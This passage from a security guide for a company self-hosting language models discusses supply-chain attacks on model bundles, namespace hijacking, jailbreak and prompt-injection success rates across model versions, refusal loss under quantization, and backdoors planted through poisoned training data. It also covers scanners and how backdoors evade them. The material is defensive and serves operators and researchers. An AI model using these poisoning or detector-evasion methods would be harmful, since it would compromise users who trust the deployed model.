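The alternative to scanning is to block every function that a model does not need. PickleBall, a loader that builds a list of permitted functions for each machine-learning library, stopped all 84 malicious files in the older collection but also refused 51 of the 252 benign ones. For the example company, accepting only safetensors is simpler than scanning or blocking. Scanners are still useful for the occasional model that exists only as a pickle file, but a clean result does not prove that the file is safe.

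### Changing the answers without touching the weights

A model with genuine weights can still give altered answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies attacks through the wrapper, which is the code that builds the prompts and formats the answers, and through the metadata, which is the set of configuration files that the wrapper reads. In the paper's scenario, an attacker modifies these two parts of a benign model, leaving the weights, training data and inference server unchanged, and uploads the bundle to a public site, where other developers mistake it for an official release.

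The attack is called conjunctive because it needs both the wrapper and the metadata to work. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two values that look like ordinary checksums. One is calculated from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. When the software runs, the wrapper recalculates both values and, if they match those in the metadata, alters the model's finished answer. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. Someone who reads only the metadata or only the wrapper may not notice anything wrong.

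Arif and colleagues tested the method on fifteen language and vision models, using harmless changes such as adding a banner to the answer. The switch worked every time. On the five models in their main comparison, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of answers. Accuracy on standard tests barely changed. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, it fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The extra delay averaged under 0.5%. An operator who tested the bundle for accuracy and speed would probably have approved it.

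Adding a disclaimer or highlighting text succeeded every time, but reordering recommendations worked in only 17% of cases and reordering sources in 0.5%, mainly because few answers contained a suitable list.

The researchers then tried four defences: inspecting the metadata, scanning the wrapper, filtering suspicious output, and signing the weights but not the wrapper or metadata. The change was still visible in 68% to 82% of answers. These figures are hard to interpret because, for example, the rate for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 98% to 75% with signed weights, although checking the signature on unmodified weights cannot remove a banner from an answer. Something else in the test, such as the way the software formatted or read the answers, must have caused at least part of the drop.

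The threat model also has a weakness. The published files do not contain the secret key, so somebody has to supply it on the victim's server, for example as an environment variable. An outsider who only uploads a bundle cannot do that, so the design suits an insider or a contractor better than an anonymous uploader. An anonymous attacker might not need such an elaborate method, because a wrapper is often an ordinary program that few users read before running.

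The study still supports signing the whole bundle, not just the weights. According to Arif and colleagues, this would block the attack, provided the operator checks that the signature belongs to the original publisher. This check is needed because anyone who re-uploads a modified bundle can sign it too. Arif and colleagues also propose a filter that compares the running wrapper with a trusted copy, which works only if the operator has one.

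The example company already uses Open WebUI, LiteLLM and vLLM as its own wrapper to handle prompts and answers, so it can take the weights from the publisher and ignore any start-up scripts that come with them. The chat template and configuration files are harder to avoid, so somebody should read any changes to them before each update.

### How a model name can lead to different files

These checks apply only to the files that somebody examined. The server may download different files next time, even under the same Hugging Face name (account name and model name). The simplest reason is that a name without a revision ID refers to the latest version on the main branch, so the files can change whenever someone updates that branch.

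*Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name, and every program that still requests that name will download the new files.

The same can happen after a publisher moves a model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. According to SC Media, the redirect stops if the publisher deletes the old account and somebody else re-registers it, then uploads a model with the same name. Downloads never fail in the meantime, so operators get no warning that the source has changed.

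Unit 42's researchers registered several abandoned names to demonstrate the attack. They also found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, so choosing a model from a large company's catalogue did not protect users. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers gained access to the underlying cloud infrastructure in both cases, and that thousands of open-source projects were vulnerable because of how they referred to models.

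Specifying a commit ID, rather than a branch name or tag, prevents the substitution. Hugging Face stores models with Git, a version-control system that calculates each commit's ID from the files and their history, so a new owner cannot in practice give different files the old ID. If the repository no longer contains that commit, the download fails rather than fetching the new owner's files.

The company should pin the commit ID of a revision it has examined, since pinning a malicious commit keeps the server loading it. It also needs an ID for every repository the model uses, because the tokenizer or extra Python code may come from a different one. It should keep its own copy of the files so that the server can still start if the publisher deletes the model.

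The slimmer Open WebUI image downloads an embedding model. Pinning the image does not pin that model, so the company should put a checked copy of the model on the server before the program first starts.

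## What a new version of the weights repairs and changes

An operator can keep a model's files unchanged indefinitely by pinning a commit ID, but it is less clear when a pinned model is out of date. Developers can usually fix a security flaw in a program by correcting particular lines of code and leaving the rest alone. Weights have no such lines, so developers who want a model to refuse a certain kind of request have to train it further or train a new one. Both change numbers that the model also uses for everything else.

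Safety evaluations mostly measure two weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an uploaded document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Susceptibility is a matter of degree, so nobody can name the version that introduced or ended either weakness. These weaknesses usually have no CVE number, and a vulnerability scanner won't warn an operator that a model is three generations old.

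Training can greatly reduce a model's vulnerability to prompt injection without eliminating it. Fewer than 5% of attacks in existing benchmarks succeed against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. But *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports a 32% success rate against it when researchers replayed attacks written for a competition against other models. In a later public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training method mattered more than its general ability.

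### Whether newer versions are safer

The most direct comparison of successive open-weight models is by Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, and covers four generations of Google's Gemma. A search program started from 400 harmful requests and disguised them with tactics such as role play, unusual encodings and claims of authority. It kept the best attack for each combination of tactic, encoding and subject, and repeated this for 200 rounds. A small language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs except in the second row, which comes from a single run:

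| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed against this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| The original requests, without disguise | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Developed attacks on cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Developed attacks on misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

An operator who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 therefore probably got a model that was easier to jailbreak. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in every run, but three runs are too few for statistical significance. The models also grew with each generation, so the table doesn't separate the effect of a newer version from the effect of a larger model. The judge is another weak point, because a larger model agreed with it on only 34 of 46 answers the judge had labelled harmful. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted Gemma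 3's safety training, though Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best.

Mitra also replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the others, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. Testing an update with a saved collection of old attacks can therefore be misleading. Such a test would have made Gemma 3 look safer than Gemma 2, because attacks from other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 at most 6.7% of the time. Attacks developed for Gemma 3 itself succeeded five times as often.

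Newer models do not always resist prompt injection better than older ones. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a command line and 40 jobs, such as debugging a program or deploying an application, and hid malicious instructions in the files and program output that the models would read. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 20.9% and 25.7% for two models of the previous Qwen generation. In Meta's Llama family, the newer model did worse, with attacks succeeding 29.9% of the time against Llama 3.2 3B and 22.0% against the slightly older Llama 3.1 8B.

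 Both comparisons mix version with size, and Qwen3-4B faced fewer than half as many attacks as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

More recent Qwen models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B. That figure is closer to a minimum, because a real attacker can adapt to the model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures a related problem, how often a model breaks its constraints while pursuing a goal. Between two generations, the rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8% for a small Qwen model and fell from 35.4% to 28.8% for a large one. With only 40 scenarios, both changes could be due to chance.

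Comparing only a model family's first and latest versions can miss a worse one in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. For the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it widened in between. The widening appeared with 50 samples per task but not with one.

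Hosted models show the same unevenness. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports that two kinds of jailbreak succeeded 2.72% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1.

The newest model in a family was often the most resistant, as Gemma 4 was, but enough updates reduced resistance that a higher version number is weak evidence of a safer model.

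### Right answers that become wrong

A new version can also fail on ordinary questions that the old one handled, even when it is better on average. Suppose the example company tests two versions on 1,000 questions from its own work, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
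| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 50 answers and gets 30 wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call these 30 negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of the answers that used to be right, here 30 / 900 = 3.3%. The two accuracy figures show only the net gain of 20 correct answers, which could also come from 20 corrections and no negative flips, or from 100 corrections and 80 negative flips. To count the negative flips, the company has to compare the answers one by one.

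Despite its higher accuracy, this update leaves the company worse off if a new error does more than 50 / 30, or about 1.7, times as much harm as an old one. That is quite possible, because staff may have learned which of the old model's answers to check.

Measured rates vary enormously. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are some of their results:

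| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right before | Of these, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP, short programs | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
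| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH, harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

The 29.3% figure for Qwen overstates what most users would notice. The models had to choose an option without working through the problem, and Qwen2.5 answered only about 42% of the questions correctly, so some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses. Negative flips on this test were more common on questions where the old model had been unsure. That pattern was weaker in mathematics and programming, so operators have less warning there of which answers will change.

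*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) explains that a language model can't be divided into functions and tested one at a time, which is how developers guard against regressions in other software. It also reports regressions after even the slightest changes in training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, when the gain in accuracy was small. A minor update may therefore need as much checking as a major one.

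An operator with enough GPU memory could run both versions and send the old one the questions that the new one may get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with a tenth of the questions, chosen by signals such as the new model's confidence. In one case it caught 40% of the negative flips, the questions that only the old model gets right. But using the old model also loses any answer that only the new one gets right, and just one of the three updates tested showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems. For a company with a single server, this hardly justifies running a second model.

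### Fine-tuning and quantization

Operators also change weights themselves. A company may fine-tune a model by training it further on the company's own examples. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and *Q-realign* (2026) adds that a dataset may contain unsafe material its owner hasn't noticed. A publisher's safety results therefore don't carry over to a fine-tuned copy. The company also has to repeat the fine-tuning and its tests whenever it adopts a new version of the original model.

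Quantization is more common, since many operators could not fit the full model into memory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quantized copy that still answers well also still refuses harmful requests. The study compared 45 quantized copies of six models with the most precise version available. It flagged a copy as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. In the GGUF formats, the digit after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are two methods of storing weights in 4 bits.

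| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0 | 16 | 0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 |

The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. Anyone who checked only quality would have approved it. The number of bits is evidently not the only cause, because Q4_K_M also uses about 4 bits and produced no hidden dangers, though Kadadekar rejected one of its six copies after the full set of safety checks. Language models did the judging, and the largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the bigger models that companies tend to run.

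Quantization can affect a model's safety in either direction. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites findings that it sometimes makes a model refuse more. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites cases where a weakness was dormant at full precision and appeared only in the 4-bit copy. Kadadekar points to work showing that an attacker can plant such a weakness. Operators should therefore run safety tests on the exact copy they will deploy.

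### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor for research. A short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. A harmful version might write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company.

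Malware scanners that detect code in pickle files can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the wethe weights file contains only numbers. Comparing the new file with the old one doesn't reveal it either, because any training changes almost all the numbers. Ordinary tests also miss it unless they happen to include the trigger.

Planting a backdoor takes little poisoned training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's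 training data.

An attacker would want a backdoor that does something more useful than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data only gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The experiments don't show how many poisoned documents would get past a publisher's data filters, or whether a backdoor would survive the publisher's later safety training. Still, an honest publisher that trains on public web pages could unknowingly sign a backdoored model, so a signature is limited evidence that a model is safe.

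Backdoor detection has improved. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without the operator needing to know what they do. Because a backdoored model tends to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor, the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then searches them for phrases that draw an unusual share of the model's attention and make its output abnormally predictable, and ranks these as possible triggers.

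*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

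Triggers based on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that comparing weights can reveal a trigger under favourable conditions. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy, then ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on it. This ranking is nearly useless by itself, because even two unrelated clean copies produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each score departs from its average across several clean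 copies. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result out of 49,152 was "ledger".

The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in models with well under a billion parameters. It failed on all eight models that Khilar had trained to keep the score that reveals a backdoor low, and their backdoors worked as well as before. The method also needs a trusted original, so an operator can use it on a stranger's fine-tuned copy of Qwen but not on a new Qwen release, which has none.

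Finding a trigger does not remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Khilar also cites proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those proofs don't cover backdoors planted through poisoned training data, but they rule out a universal test. Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Choosing a reputable publisher and limiting what the model can do are still more dependable than any scan.

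### Keeping the old model or replacing it

A company that runs its own model should be able to rely on its earlier test results as long as nobody changes the weights or the software and settings around them. Customers of a hosted model cannot count on this. For example, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues could not finish their measurements on Claude 3 Haiku because the model was retired before they had run it on the tasks without attacks.

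Attackers benefit from the same stability. Anyone can download the weights that the company uses and practice attacks on them for months, and a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on every identical one. Replacing the model disrupts this even if the new one is no more resistant, since few of Mitra's attacks worked on another generation. The disruption is temporary, because attackers can download the new weights too.

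Operators can also strengthen an old model without changing its weights. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against jailbreaks into five types, and only one of them, fine-tuning, requires new weights. The others filter the input or output, add safety instructions to the system prompt, or intervene while the model generates its answer. Similar measures work to some extent against prompt injection. On a set of particularly vulnerable tasks, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues reduced the success rate of injections from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding explicit warnings to the prompt. Two separate filter models left the rate at about 44%. The warnings also made some models complete fewer of their tasks, with a drop of 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B.

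Resistance to prompt injection matters more when the model can do more. If the example company's model only answers questions in a chat window, an instruction hidden in an uploaded document can produce a misleading answer but cannot delete files or send email. The company can reasonably keep a well-tested model until a newer one does clearly better on its own questions. If the company lets the model run commands or read incoming mail, a successful injection can do much more harm, so the company should look for a more resistant model early and accept some negative flips.

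The end of a publisher's support is less drastic for weights than for a program, because the files keep working and no newly discovered coding error can make the numbers themselves unsafe to load. The company does lose corrections to the tokenizer, the chat template and any accompanying code, along with the prospect of a better-trained successor that behaves similarly. The more serious deadline may come from the inference server. If a future vLLM release stops supporting the model's design, the company can keep the model only by staying on an old vLLM version or maintaining the missing support itself. Once that old version has a serious flaw that attackers can reach, replacing the model is the safer choice, even if it still answers well.

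## Choosing what to update, testing it and protecting what must wait

Age alone does not show whether an old version of vLLM has become too dangerous to keep. The operator also needs to know whether it contains a known flaw, whether an attacker could reach that flaw on this particular server, and whether attackers are already using it. Each answer calls for a different response:

| State of the component | How the operator finds out | Sensible response |
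|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A newer release exists | Update on a normal maintenance day, after a cooldown |
| Contains a known flaw | An advisory covers the installed version | Check whether the flaw matters on this server |
| Contains a reachable flaw | The server runs the flawed code, and someone untrusted can send input to it | Close the route now, or install the fix within days |
| Under attack | A catalogue such as CISA's records attacks on the flaw | Act the same day if the flaw is also reachable |

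A component doesn't have to pass through these states in order. Ollama for Windows had known flaws in its newest version, and attackers can be exploiting a flaw that a given server doesn't expose. For example, CVE-2026-35030, a LiteLLM flaw rated critical, let attackers bypass the login, but according to LiteLLM (2026) it affected only gateways whose administrators had turned on login with JWTs, signed tokens that another system issues. That setting is off by default, so most operators would have received a critical alert about a flaw that didn't affect them.

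A flaw can also become reachable while the component's files stay the same. The vLLM video flaw was harmless on a server with a text model. If the company had dismissed the alert for that reason, installing a video model later would have made the flaw reachable without triggering a new alert from the scanner. The company should therefore write down why it dismissed an alert, and reread those notes whenever it changes a model or a setting.

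### Bills of materials and exploitability statements

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system and their versions. A tool can build one by reading a lock file, searching a container image or observing a running program. A scanner then looks up each entry in vulnerability databases to show the operator which components have known flaws.

The list also helps with malicious releases. After the March attack on LiteLLM, the software company Comet had every engineer, product manager and solutions engineer run a script that searched their machines for the package, according to its *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Comet found no infected machines. With current lists for all its laptops, it could have searched the lists first.

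An exploitability statement, known as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), gives the supplier's judgement on whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. A supplier can justify "not affected", for example, by stating that the product never runs the flawed code. Scanners that read the statement can then hide the alert.

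Operators need a way to filter alerts because most are irrelevant. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, built software bills of materials for 2,414 open-source repositories and checked a smaller set of alerts by hand. Of these, 92.0% were false alarms, mainly because the program never called the flawed code. An automatic analysis of function calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms. At those rates, the analysis would cut 100 alerts to about 43, provided it removed no real ones, and someone would still have to review those 43 to find the 8 real ones.

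Call analysis is hard to automate fully because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the main databases often don't list the flawed function. It can also miss code that a program selects by name while running, which is common in Python applications with plugins. It also doesn't determine who can connect to the server.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), an account of a meeting of US government practitioners, reports that adoption of exploitability statements remains low and that companies rarely write them unless a customer demands them. The participants traced the idea to a large supplier that wanted to reduce its support costs, which is a reason to read "not affected" with some care. Zhou and colleagues point out that the format only conveys a conclusion, and somebody at the supplier still has to do the analysis.

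A statement also covers only the product it names. Suppose Open WebUI's developers say a flaw in an image library doesn't affect Open WebUI because it never opens the dangerous image type. If the company has installed a plugin that does open that type, the flaw is reachable and the statement doesn't apply. Rasheed and colleagues built four small Java programs to test cases like this and found that popular scanners handled the statements inconsistently.

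A larger gap is that a bill of materials doesn't record copied code. The ShadowMQ flaws spread through this kind of copying. Rasheed and colleagues cite an earlier search that found 419 vulnerable copies of one version of a Java library. They expect the problem to grow, because AI coding tools often write code directly into a project instead of adding a dependency.

Lists made from a lock file also leave out native libraries inside Python packages, such as OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg. Tools that search an image's compiled files may find these copies, but only if they can identify them. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) reports that most components in automatically generated lists match nothing in the vulnerability databases. A missing match can mean that nobody has reported a flaw, or that the database uses another name for the component, as with the PyTorch advisory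 filed under `pytorch` instead of `torch`.

For a model, the list can record the repository, commit ID, file hashes and quantization format. These details identify the exact copy the company is running, but the company has to test that copy to find out whether it is good enough.

For a single server, half a page of notes may be more useful than any of these formats. The notes would record which features are on, who can connect to each program and which keys each program holds. When a scanner lists flaws, an administrator can use the notes to dismiss most of them in minutes.

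### Vulnerable dependencies in 52 model repositories

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at how developers of open-source language models manage their dependencies. They collected the GitHub repositories of 52 models, extracted the Python packages each uses, and matched them with 890 vulnerabilities from a commercial database. They also read 914 merged code changes that mentioned security and identified 100 that fixed real vulnerabilities.

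| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Repositories with dependency files that listed a vulnerable version | 25 of 33 (75.8%) |
| Exact versions with a known flaw | 19.8% |
| Version ranges that allowed a flawed version | 28.5% |
| Repositories with merged vulnerability fixes | 9 of 52 (17.3%) |
| Fixes that were dependency updates | 79 of 100 |
| Median time from a clean release to the update | 11 days |
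| Median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure | 56.2 months |

(Elsewhere the paper counts 30 repositories with dependency files instead of 33, so the first percentage is approximate.)

The 75.8% figure probably overstates the problem because a version range counted as vulnerable if it allowed any flawed version, even though a new installation would normally get the newest one. The figure for exact versions is more reliable, since an installer must use them. StarCoder, a model for programming, pinned two packages to exact versions, and both had known flaws.

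The median of 11 days also offers limited reassurance because it covers only the updates that developers made and excludes repositories that never updated. The slowest update took 502 days. Only nine repositories had any vulnerability fixes, and the number of fixes correlated strongly with a repository's popularity. Most encouragingly, 79 of the 100 fixes involved updating a dependency to a newer version, which usually takes far less work than rewriting code.

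These repositories are mostly research code, not running services. An operator who downloads a model's weights and loads them in vLLM never installs the packages in the model's own dependency file. Three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 71% of the vulnerabilities, and the example server needs none of them. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws. Their results are good evidence that model developers neglect dependency files, but little evidence of how many AI servers are open to attack.

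### Why operators delay

Some operators know they need an update but can't install it. Nguyen and colleagues sorted a sample of 753 posts from developers' security discussions by subject, defining security broadly enough to include accidental crashes. The most common subject was incompatible files, frameworks and environments, which came up in about 35% of posts. Insecure dependencies came up in 24%.

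GPU drivers are a typical obstacle to updating. Containers share the driver of the machine they run on, so a vLLM image built for a newer CUDA version may not start until an administrator updates the driver and reboots. Older cards may be unable to run the new image at all. CUDA 13 dropped support for NVIDIA's Volta generation, which includes the V100, still common in university clusters. Operators of these cards depend on publishers who still build for CUDA 12, and could eventually need new hardware to get a security fix.

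Sites without an internet connection, such as some hospitals and defence laboratories, have to carry updates in on approved media. Each batch should include a fresh copy of the vulnerability scanner's database, because a scanner using March's database will miss a flaw that became public in April. Malware on an isolated server usually can't send anything out, which is a benefit of working offline.

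Operators also delay because updates break things, and LiteLLM has documented its own failures in unusual detail. Its gateway kept a record of each failed request to a model service. A one-line change in August 2026 made each record include the earlier ones, so in version 1.100.0 the data roughly doubled with every retry. One customer's gateways ran out of memory in two waves between 7 and 9 September, and users received thousands of server errors.

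The developers had already fixed the fault on 3 September, but only for the next version. Two days later they declared 1.100.0 stable without the fix. According to LiteLLM's incident report, the fault occurred only when a model service was failing and the Redis database was unreachable at the same time. According to the release notes in LiteLLM's *v1.100.1*, either problem is enough. Even operators without Redis should therefore have installed the repaired version.

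On 13 September, an installer with a seven-day cooldown could have skipped the repaired version 1.100.1, which was about four days old, and chosen the faulty 1.100.0, which was about eight days old. Before installing any release that has passed its cooldown, an operator should check whether a patch release has followed it.

The fault in version 1.91.0 raised costs without causing errors. Model providers can store the beginning of a long conversation so that they don't have to process it again with each message. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, but storing new text costs more than the normal price. According to LiteLLM's report on the fault, the gateway began moving certain instructions to the front of the conversation, which made the stored text useless. The share of input that came from storage fell from about 90% to 25–45%, and affected teams' daily spending doubled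 or tripled.

This affected only teams that used Claude Code through one of two interfaces to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Every answer was still correct. A customer noticed the higher bills two days after the release, and LiteLLM published a fix four days later. The developers had tested the change with single requests, which cannot show a fault that builds up over a conversation.

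A third case shows how caution about malicious releases can lead to a different kind of failure. FutureSearch, the company whose engineer discovered the March malware, upgraded LiteLLM in June to fix a fault with parallel tool calls. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026), the new version removed labels that callers attach to their requests, unless an administrator had allowed them. This was a security measure to stop one team from charging its costs to another. FutureSearch used those labels to bill its customers, so for six and a half days it charged them almost nothing while still paying the model providers.

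FutureSearch's tests had passed, and its alerts triggered only when spending rose too fast. LiteLLM had removed the restriction from newer versions three weeks before the upgrade, but FutureSearch had routinely stayed a release or two behind since March. The change was listed under "Breaking changes" in the notes for 1.83.10, an intermediate version the company had skipped. Operators who jump several versions at once need to read the notes for all of them.

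### Testing on a copy, partial rollout and rollback

These faults would all have passed a quick test in which someone asks the new version a question and gets a sensible answer. They suggest a better set of tests for a gateway:

| Fault in LiteLLM, 2026 | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| The gateway closed connections that were still in use, by default after ten minutes (February) | A test that runs for at least half an hour |
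| vLLM rejected every embedding request from the gateway (February) | A test of each kind of request, not just chat |
| Billing labels disappeared (1.83.10) | A comparison of recorded costs with the number of requests |
| Stored text went unused (1.91.0) | The cost of a long conversation before and after the update |
| Memory grew with each retry (1.100.0) | A test with one model service and Redis switched off |

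The company should run these tests on a copy of its system with the same settings and a recent copy of the database. LiteLLM's *Memory Issue Classification & Reproduction* also recommends reproducing memory faults in an environment that mirrors the real one. The copy should have its own keys with low spending limits, so that a malicious release would give an attacker a few euros of credit rather than access to the company's main accounts. The database copy also needs protection because it may contain the real keys and everyone's conversations.

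In a partial rollout, a few people use the new version while everyone else stays on the old one. This catches faults that nobody thought to test for, but only with enough use. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in 100 requests, and it takes about 3,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. Ten volunteers who each send 50 requests a day would need six days to send that many.

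The gateway is small enough for the company to run two versions side by side, each with its own database in case the new version changes the database structure. The inference server is harder to duplicate because two copies of a large model may not fit in GPU memory. With only one server, the company can test the new version of vLLM overnight and return to the old one in the morning. A partial rollout does little to protect against a malicious release, since a single infected copy can steal the keys it holds.

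To be able to return to the previous version, known as a rollback, the company has to keep the old image, its settings and a database backup from just before the update, and should practise restoring them. Restoring the backup loses any conversations since the update, so the decision to roll back gets harder every day. It helps to agree beforehand on what would trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of errors or costs. If the update repaired a flaw that attackers could reach, rolling back restores the flaw, and the company has to block the route to it in some other way.

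### Protecting a server that has to wait

An operator who can't update yet can still make an attack less likely or less harmful. Some of the same measures limit a malicious release:

| Measure | Against a known flaw | Against a malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| No public access | Keeps strangers away from the flaw | No help, because the update brings the malware in |
| Restricted outgoing connections | Makes it harder to steal data or reach internal machines | Can stop stolen keys from leaving and further malware from arriving |
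| Few stored credentials | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to steal |
| Separate accounts and containers | Confines the attacker to one program | Confines the malware to one program |

Removing public access is usually the quickest and most effective protection against known flaws. The company should let only the gateway connect to vLLM, and only the chat application and a few administrators connect to the gateway. Staff who work from home can connect through a VPN that requires a company login.

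vLLM needs no internet access once its model files are on the disk, so the company can block that access completely if nobody needs to submit links to images. The gateway needs to reach only the two paid services. The March malware sent stolen data to `models.litellm.cloud` (Openwall, 2026). An administrator might have thought this address genuine in a log, but a rule that allows only the two providers' addresses would have blocked it. The malware also requested access tokens from the internal service that cloud providers use to give credentials to customers' machines, so an operator in the cloud should block that service for every program that doesn't need it.

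An attacker may still be able to send data through a service that these rules allow. Malware with full control of the machine can also change the machine's own firewall, so the rules are stronger on a separate device or in the cloud provider's settings.

A gateway needs keys to work, so "few credentials" means keys that can do little. The company can create keys solely for this gateway, give each a monthly spending limit, and withhold rights to manage the provider account. The server shouldn't hold logins for code repositories or backups. The company can also limit access within the server by running each program under its own user account, which has no administrator rights and can read only that program's files.

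Operators can also control where updates come from. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends a private package mirror that offers only vetted versions. This suits an organisation with many machines, but for one server, pinned digests achieve nearly the same with less work.

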